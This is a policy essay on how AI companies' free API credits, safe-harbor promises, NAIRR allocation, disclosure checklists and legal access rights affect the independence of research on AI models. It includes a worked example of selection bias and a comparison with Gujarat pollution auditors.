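The legal safe harbor is a company's promise not to sue researchers. Under US law, getting past a model's safeguards might expose a researcher to a civil claim for using a computer in ways its owner has not authorized, or for getting around technical protections on copyrighted material. The team cited a case suggesting that this risk is real. When the New York Times sued OpenAI, the company accused the newspaper of hacking its model to produce evidence. The promise would not cover criminal law, which a company cannot waive.

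Under the technical safe harbor, a company would promise to make all reasonable efforts not to penalize the accounts of good-faith researchers, and would agree not to restrict research because it might hurt the company's interests. It would have independent people review applications for access, let researchers appeal suspensions, and restore accounts suspended by mistake.

In return, researchers would have to respect users' privacy, avoid causing damage, report flaws promptly and, where the rules require it, keep the details secret for a set period, usually 90 days. Their protection would depend on how they behave, so the company would not need to choose them first, which is the main difference from a credit program. The lecturer testing diabetes advice would have the same protection whether she won an award, paid for the testing herself or had published something the company hated.

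Longpre and colleagues argue that the legal promise would not help criminals who pose as researchers, because people who break the rules would get no protection. The technical promise is harder to keep, because a company that sees dangerous prompts can't easily tell who is sending them. The team accepts that some researchers may need approval in advance, and suggests that universities or nonprofits give it instead of the company. The University of Michigan has played a similar role for researchers who use Meta's social media data.

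Developers have adopted parts of this proposal. OpenAI responded to an early draft by extending its existing safe harbor to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research", although Longpre and colleagues thought the scope of these terms was still unclear. At that time, Anthropic and Meta reserved the sole right to decide whether someone was acting in good faith. A promise on those terms gives researchers little protection, since the company can withdraw it just when they need it.

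Longpre and colleagues knew of researchers who had lost accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney while doing research in the public interest. Midjourney repeatedly suspended the accounts of one artist who showed that its image generator reproduced copyrighted work. It gave no refunds, and Longpre's team says the cost to the artist quickly reached hundreds of dollars. For someone with a $1,000 award, that would be a large part of the budget.

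Since then, the most visible changes have helped evaluators that the companies choose, but they do nothing for a doctoral student whose account has just disappeared. In September 2026 several developers, including Anthropic, promised the White House that they would work with independent external auditors or evaluators. Anthropic has also taken on the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. Its standard for such evaluators is demanding on paper: they should have expertise, hold no equity in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally.

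Safe harbors can't replace credits, because a promise not to sue doesn't pay for tests. But they would do more than credits for someone who already has $300 and is afraid to spend it on a jailbreak study. Companies could offer both, and the safe harbors would probably cost them less.

### How honest studies can add up to a misleading picture

A company doesn't need to influence any researcher to distort what the public learns. It only has to choose which researchers to fund.

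Suppose people use a chatbot for 100 purposes, such as getting medical advice or writing contracts, and researchers could do one study of each. Fifty of these studies would reveal a serious fault. The chatbot's developer funds 30% of the studies that would reveal a fault and 60% of those that wouldn't. Without its credit program, only 10% of each kind would happen.

| | All possible studies | With the program | Without it |
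|---|---|---|---|
| **Finds a serious fault** | 50 | 15 | 5 |
| **Finds no serious fault** | 50 | 30 | 5 |
| **Total** | 100 | 45 | 10 |
| **Share that find a fault** | 50% | 33% | 50% |

The program raises the number of known faults from 5 to 15. It also makes the chatbot look safer than it is, because readers see faults in a third of the studies when the true figure is half. Every researcher in the example reports honestly, so stricter conduct rules would not help.

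Whether this program is good depends on what people want to know. For an engineer who wants to fix the chatbot, 15 faults are clearly better than 5. A hospital deciding whether to trust the chatbot for a purpose that nobody has studied needs to know how often it fails, and the unfunded studies would give a better answer. (Ten studies are very few, though. By chance, anywhere from two to eight of them could easily have found a fault.)

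A bigger budget alone would not remove the bias. The share of funded studies that find a fault is

*p* × *F* / (*p* × *F* + *q* × *C*)

Here *F* is the number of possible studies that would find a fault, *C* is the number that wouldn't, and *p* and *q* are the fractions of each that the company funds. If the company halved both fractions, to 15% and 30%, the program would reveal half as many faults, but the share would still be a third, because *p* and *q* affect it only through their ratio. If a tenth of rejected applicants went ahead without credits, the share would rise only slightly, to about 37%.

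The company can't know in advance what a study will find, but reviewers can often guess, so it can still choose this way. A proposal to test a promising new safeguard is more likely to produce good news than a proposal to follow up users' complaints. An applicant who has published three damning papers will probably publish another. Reviewers who prefer constructive projects could produce the figures in the table without discussing the company's reputation. The same figures could also arise if the harshest critics never apply.

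The bias could also be in the opposite direction. OpenAI asks for research on misuse and unfairness, and its reviewers might favor proposals that seem likely to find faults. If the two percentages in the example were reversed, 30 of the 45 funded studies would find a fault, and the chatbot would look worse than it is. Journals may add to this bias, because studies that find faults are more interesting than studies that don't. Neither company publishes its rejected proposals, so outsiders can't tell which way the real programs are biased.

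### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best-known experiment on this kind of conflict of interest took place in the Indian state of Gujarat, where certain industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution and report to the state regulator. The plants chose and paid the auditors, so an auditor who reported too many violations could expect to lose customers.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system over two years. They randomly chose about half of 473 plants for the new rules, while the rest hired auditors as before. Under the new rules, the researchers randomly assigned each plant an auditor and paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central pool, so plants couldn't choose or reward an agreeable auditor. Other technicians repeated the measurements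 at a random sample of plants. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors hired by the plants reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, the fine solid matter in smoke. Repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit.

Auditors working under the new rules were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard. The plants themselves also changed. Those under the new rules cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations compared with the others, and most of the reduction came from the worst polluters. (A standard deviation measures how much plants typically differ from one another, so this was a modest but real improvement.)

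The experiment is strong evidence that how auditors are chosen and paid affects what they report. It is weaker evidence about payment alone, because the experiment introduced random assignment, central payment, repeat measurements and rewards for accuracy together. An auditor who knows that someone may repeat the measurement has a good reason to be honest regardless of who pays.

### Researchers with credits and hired auditors

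A lecturer with a $1,000 award is in a very different position from an auditor in Gujarat under the old system, and METR is somewhere in between.

| | Researcher with API credits | METR at Anthropic | Gujarat auditor, old system |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What the company gives** | Use of a product it sells to anyone | Internal access, workspace and free tokens | The auditor's income |
| **Who picks the evaluator** | The company, from those who apply | The company | The plant |
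| **Who sees the findings** | The public | The public, apart from redactions | The regulator |
| **What a harsh report could cost** | The next award | Access that nobody else can offer | Future customers |
| **Can others check the work?** | Yes, for the price of the API calls, if the authors share their prompts | Only the parts that Anthropic allows METR to publish | Only by measuring the pollution again |

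A Gujarat plant needed a favorable report from its auditor to satisfy the regulator, but OpenAI doesn't need a paper from any particular award holder. The auditor sold the same service every year, so it depended on keeping its customers happy. An academic gets one small award, lives on a university salary and benefits from a reputation for finding things out. It would be unreasonable to expect academics with credits to falsify results at anything like the rate of those auditors, and nothing in the research on credit programs suggests that they do.

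In both cases, the company under examination chooses who examines it. Assigning auditors at random removed that choice in Gujarat, and an outside body that distributed pooled credits could do the same for AI research. This would deal with the problem in the invented example, where the funded studies were all accurate but still gave the wrong overall impression. It would not make individual researchers more honest, but most of them presumably are honest already.

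The comparison is more uncomfortable for METR. Anthropic chose it, works with it repeatedly and benefits from being able to say that an outside group has examined its safety claims. METR has published conclusions that must have been unwelcome to the company, which the auditors in Gujarat rarely did. But technicians in Gujarat could go back to a chimney and measure the smoke again. Nobody outside Anthropic can check METR's November assessment in the same way, because most of the best evidence behind it is redacted and there is no agreed way to measure the risk.

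## What would keep the benefits and reduce the steering?

Companies could keep giving away credits but give up some of their influence over the research. The main proposals are to disclose who received credits, let an outside body distribute them, offer free use of open-weight models, and give researchers a legal right of access. Disclosure takes the least effort, but it mostly makes steering easier to see and does little to prevent it.

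### Asking authors who paid

In July 2026 Feuerriegel, Barrie and colleagues published *A reporting checklist for large language models in behavioural science* in *Nature Human Behaviour*. The checklist, called GUIDE-LLM, has core items that every paper should report and optional ones that add context. One core item covers support from any organization with a financial interest in language models, including free access to computing or models, so API credits count. Authors should also report support for their other recent projects, whether or not they think it influenced their work.

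Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, asked ten models how it would feel to win or lose money. Their answer to this item contains the following information:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| **Anything to report?** | Yes |
| **Employment** | Marks works for the bank NatWest, which had no role in the research |
| **Who paid for API access** | The Swiss National Science Foundation, through a grant |
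| **Cost and route** | About $70, through OpenRouter |
| **Support from AI companies** | None |

OpenRouter passes requests on to many companies' models, so a small public grant let the team compare models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and several others. With $70 in OpenAI credits, they could have tested only OpenAI's models. However, OpenRouter doesn't report some of the settings that the model companies apply.

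*Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 968 people practiced comforting a chatbot that ran on GPT-4o through OpenAI's API. The team used the same checklist, answered "No" to the item on support, and declared no competing interests. They didn't identify who paid for the API in their answer, and the item didn't require them to.

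Counting only the "Yes" answers would wrongly include Marks and Vollberg's paper among those with industry support. Still, a "No" is more useful than an acknowledgments section that doesn't mention credits. But nobody checks the answers, and public records showed only a small part of the company funding that Bak-Coleman and colleagues found on researchers' CVs.

An optional GUIDE-LLM item on why authors chose their model may reveal more about steering. Its suggested reasons include cost and availability through a university. Marks and Vollberg said they chose one of their two main models partly because it was efficient enough for long runs. If the item were compulsory, some authors would probably say they chose a model because it was free, while others would give a more scholarly reason.

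Dong and colleagues propose their own checklist for language processing. Researchers would report which provider and platform they used, how many requests they sent and roughly what they spent. GUIDE-LLM also covers how researchers accessed the model but makes reporting the cost optional. Dong and colleagues don't ask who paid, so a team could follow their checklist and report spending $900 without revealing that the money was OpenAI's. Another team with the same award might report spending nothing. It would be better to ask for the cost at list price and who paid it.

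Dong and colleagues also want authors to plan for the company retiring the model. Authors could publish the model's raw answers, name an open-weight substitute and report how it performed, or admit that nobody could then repeat the study exactly. Reporting on a substitute would reduce reliance on one company the most, because the authors would have to run at least part of the study on a model that others can keep.

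Reporting what experiments cost could hurt poorer laboratories. A reviewer who sees that an experiment cost $11 may think it too small and ask for a more expensive model. Dong and colleagues say reviewers should never treat spending as a condition for acceptance, or the absence of the newest commercial model as a weakness in itself. Journals could hide the cost until after they decide on a paper, but Dong and colleagues want it reported so that reviewers can judge how much the study depends on a paid service.

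Earlier research reportedly shows that checklists can change what authors do, but nobody seems to have tested whether having to disclose credits changes which model they choose.

### Publishing the awards

Companies could publish each award's recipient, topic, amount and date. Outsiders could then find the recipients' papers without relying on acknowledgments, and check whether the awards cover as many topics as the program invites.

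Other funders of AI research already publish such lists. The UK government's AI Security Institute links to a list of the 60 projects it funded through its Alignment Project. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* names the recipients and their projects, such as FAR.AI's work on how easily people can attack language models. The Forum is an industry group whose members include OpenAI and Anthropic, so both companies should be familiar with the idea.

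To tell whether a company favors some topics over others, outsiders need to know how many proposals it received on each topic as well as which ones it accepted. Suppose it accepts 40 proposals on misuse and 10 on the harm its products do to workers. If it received 400 on misuse and 100 on workers, it accepted a tenth of each. If it received 100 of each, it accepted misuse proposals at four times the rate, which could mean that it favored the topic or that those proposals were better. The company could publish these numbers without naming anyone it rejected.

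Publishing its awards would require little from the company beyond staff time. Some researchers might not want the company's other users to know that they are testing its safeguards, but the company could wait until an award ends before listing it. A more serious drawback is that applicants would study the list to find out what wins. The list would show which projects the company selects, but it could also lead more applicants to change their topics to match, especially at Anthropic, which doesn't say which safety topics it prefers.

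### Letting someone else choose

The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) gives researchers in the United States access to computing, data and AI models. Some of these resources belong to public institutions, and companies donate others. The National Science Foundation (NSF) leads the program, which began as a pilot in January 2024.

CPS-VO's *NSF Announces Funding to Establish the National AI Research Resource Operations Center* put the number of research teams at more than 400 in 2025. By September 2026, NSF reported over 800 research projects, and Bruch (2026), in *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem*, reported about 900 research teams and educators. Most of the listed resources are computers and software, so these totals are a poor measure of how many projects used free API credits.

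When companies joined the pilot, several said what they wanted their donations to support:

| Company | Pledge | Intended use |
|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI** | Up to $1 million in credits | Research on AI safety, evaluations and societal impacts |
| **OpenAI** | Up to $250,000 in model access or ChatGPT accounts | Applied research and courses at historically Black colleges and minority-serving institutions |
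| **Anthropic** | Claude API access for 10 researchers | Projects related to climate change |
| **Microsoft** | $20 million in Azure credits, with access to OpenAI's models | Trustworthy AI, health care and scientific discovery, among others |
| **Meta** | Collaboration with researchers | Research on its Llama models |

OpenAI's $1 million for NAIRR would pay for 1,000 awards of the usual size, on much the same subjects as OpenAI's own program. Awarding it through NAIRR changes who judges the proposals more than it changes the topics.

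According to *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026), researchers submit a proposal of up to three pages, and at least two reviewers assess the plan, the team and the need for the resources. A committee then matches successful proposals with available resources. Every organization that provides resources has a representative on the committee, so OpenAI and Anthropic take part in the matching. Dahan and colleagues don't explain whether a representative can turn down a project.

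Researchers who want only government resources can ask to keep their proposals hidden from companies. This protects those who plan to study a company's failures, but they lose that company's free credits and must find another way to pay for testing closed models.

Outside review gives companies less control over which projects get credits, but it shifts some of that control to the government. NAIRR also favors certain areas, including open-source AI tools and research that makes AI easier to interpret, more secure and more trustworthy. Researchers who would have tailored their proposals to OpenAI may now tailor them to NSF. But the reviewers don't sell a model, and the program publishes each project's leader, title, abstract and allocated resources.

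Applicants can still end up using one company's models. In 2024 the NAIRR Pilot's *Frequently Asked Questions* recommended that they choose a single resource unless they specifically needed several. The program accepts requests that combine resources, but its start-up projects, which last up to three months, use only one resource.

*Requesting Resources via the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot* (Michael and Middelkoop, 2025) presents one request as an excellent example. A team wanted $16,000 in GPT-4o tokens to answer questions from its website's roughly one million monthly visitors. It expected to use 50 million input tokens and 75 million output tokens a month, which would cost $1,375 at the prices it listed, though the request gives the total as $1,335. With this award, the team would depend on OpenAI just as much as if OpenAI had given it the credits directly.

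NAIRR could use its own records to measure steering. The 2024 application let researchers pick "Choose for me" instead of naming a resource, and the program said it would move projects when a resource was full. Suppose 50 teams ask for Claude, and 20 of them get OpenAI's models because Anthropic's donation has run out. If those 20 teams keep publishing about OpenAI's models, free access probably determined what they studied, but it didn't if they pay for Claude instead. NSF (2025) planned to evaluate the pilot in fiscal year 2026, and this comparison would fit well in that evaluation.

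The program also depends on continued donations. In January 2026, cloud services from Amazon, Google and NVIDIA were "on pause". NVIDIA's donation had been the largest of the three, at $24 million worth of computing. The pause didn't necessarily mean the companies had lost interest, since the pilot would accept proposals until it ended or projects had taken all the resources, according to ALCF's *NAIRR Program*.

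Companies can also regain influence through NAIRR's Deep Partnerships, in which they work closely with selected projects. In 2025 Microsoft offered up to $3.5 million in Azure credits for research on drug discovery, new materials and chip design, according to AIM-AHEAD's *NAIRR Pilot Deep Partnerships Now Accepting Project Submissions*. Chemists may welcome the credits, but Microsoft chose the research topics.

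Public money could make NAIRR less dependent on donors. NSF is paying up to $35 million over five years for a center to run it, but the money covers coordination and support, not API credits. According to FedScoop's *NSF announces up to $35 million to stand up AI research resource*, Congress had not authorized a full-scale program by September 2025.

With outside allocation, applicants can also wait three months for an answer to a full proposal, although start-up requests take only two weeks. In 2024 the program expected applicants to have other funding for the research itself, so a lecturer without a grant might find a $1,000 award from OpenAI easier to get.

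The UK's Alignment Project uses money as well as computing resources. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research* says the company supported the project because the UK institute already had a grant process and a large pool of expert-reviewed proposals. Particle.news' *OpenAI and Microsoft Back UK Alignment Project* reports that OpenAI gave $7.5 million and said the money would not affect which projects the institute chose.

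Recipients can spend money on any company's models, a computer or a student's salary, so it gives them no reason to prefer OpenAI's products. OpenAI still influenced what they study by giving to a fund for alignment research rather than, for instance, one for research on AI and employment.

But giving cash probably costs a company more than giving credits of the same face value. If a company spends 40 cents on computing for every dollar it charges, it could spend $1 million to give researchers either $1 million in cash or $2.5 million in credits at list price. Researchers who mainly want to test that company's models would be better off with the credits, but the smaller amount of cash might be worth more to everyone else.

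### Free use of open-weight models

Governments can also make it easier to study models without a company's approval. The National Deep Inference Fabric, an NSF-funded US project, lets researchers examine and change what happens inside large open-weight models running on shared machines. NAIRR offers public hardware that researchers can use to run such models themselves, including DeltaAI, a system with 456 NVIDIA H100 chips.

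Free access to open-weight models as well as proprietary ones would address the price difference that may let credits steer research. If a student can use both GPT-4o and a large Llama model for free, she can choose the one that suits her question. She can also fine-tune the open-weight model or try to break its safeguards without risking her account at an AI company.

Studies with small models may not need a public program. Dong and colleagues, for example, ran an open-weight model on every paper in their audit using about 90 hours of computing time on a single advanced chip, including failed and repeated runs. At a rental price of, say, $4 an hour, that would cost $360.

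Public hardware matters more for the largest models, which few universities can run. Many researchers would also need help setting up these models, so the cost includes trained staff as well as chips. There is no direct evidence that public hardware programs draw researchers back from closed models, but the growth in research with engineered mice and satellite images suggests that many would use a powerful tool if it became easier to get.

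Researchers cannot use these programs to study how closed products behave, so a lecturer who wants to test a chatbot's advice to people with diabetes still needs credits or some other way to pay.

Open-weight research can also concentrate on a few companies' models, as it already does on Meta's and Alibaba's, and these companies often keep their training data secret. Dong and colleagues recommend public investment in open alternatives, but warn that developing such models takes a lot of computing power, data and skilled labor. Running a model Meta has already trained costs much less.

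### A legal right of access

Article 40 of the European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms and search engines to share data with researchers. Paragraph 12 covers publicly available data, such as public posts, and paragraph 4 lets vetted researchers obtain data that is not public.

To qualify, researchers must belong to a nonprofit institution and study systemic risks to the EU, but they can live anywhere. A national regulator decides who counts as a vetted researcher for nonpublic data, while the companies can still screen applicants for public data themselves.

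That screening has worked badly. Mimizuka and colleagues received 180 survey responses and interviewed 19 researchers between October 2024 and February 2025. Most respondents who had applied for data had been rejected or were still waiting. Some interviewees said companies had refused them without an adequate reason. Others got access but found that the API barely worked or lacked the data they needed. Many people had never applied because they didn't know they could, including 22 who were unaware of the program for Google Search.

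Mimizuka and colleagues call this situation "independence by permission", a phrase from an analysis of Meta's work with academics on the 2020 US election. It describes researchers who need a company's approval even when the company doesn't pay them. A legal right does little to prevent selection if the company decides who may use it. Having a regulator decide should prevent more of it, but the interviews took place too early to show how well regulators vet researchers who request nonpublic data.

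The law would need major changes to work for AI models. It covers platforms and search engines, not language models as such, and it deals with data that already exists. Copying a million old posts for another researcher costs a company fairly little, but a model has to generate each answer anew. Giving 100,000 researchers $1,000 of free use each would cost $100 million at list prices. Somebody would also have to set limits and decide who got more.

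A right to use closed models would also add less than it seems, because anyone in a supported country can already buy access. A researcher who fears losing her account for testing a model's safeguards would gain more from a safe harbor for that testing than from a right to free access.

The strongest reason to copy Article 40 is that researchers can't buy the companies' records of how people use chatbots. With these records, a psychologist could study whether lonely people use a chatbot more over time. But people tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and legal problems, so sharing the records would be far riskier than sharing public posts. A regulator would have to require strong privacy protection, perhaps by letting researchers analyze the data only on secure machines.

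Such a law could also steer research, though the pressure would come from legislators instead of a company. A linguist who wants to know how people phrase their questions might describe the project as a study of systemic risk because that is what the law covers.

### Would companies give less?

Companies run credit programs voluntarily and can end them, as Twitter ended its free API. If outsiders demand too much, a company might decide that a $1,000 award isn't worth the trouble.

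Some loss would be acceptable if outsiders chose better projects. Suppose a company makes 2,000 awards and half of them lead to studies that would not otherwise have happened, for a total of 1,000 extra studies. If an outside body could raise that fraction from 50% to 70%, it would need only 1,429 awards to produce the same number. The company could cut its program by

1 − *a* / *b*

without reducing the number of extra studies, where *a* is the fraction under the company's selection and *b* is the fraction under the outside body's. Here that is 1 − 0.5 / 0.7, or about 29%. If the outside body chose no better than the company, any cut would be a loss, although the studies might cover a fairer mix of questions.

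Companies have accepted some outside control. They donated to NAIRR even though other people review the proposals, and OpenAI gave money to a government program that selects its own projects. These are good reasons to doubt that companies would withdraw if any conditions were imposed. However, the companies kept some influence, because they could still name topics for their NAIRR donations and help match projects with resources.

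A company's reaction probably depends on the condition. It gives up little by publishing a list of awards, because it can still support its favorite topics and hear from researchers about its models' faults. Letting outsiders choose every project is a much bigger concession for Anthropic, which limits its safety credits to work it considers a high priority. Anthropic could start by letting an outside body distribute a tenth of its credits, then compare the resulting studies with those it chose itself.
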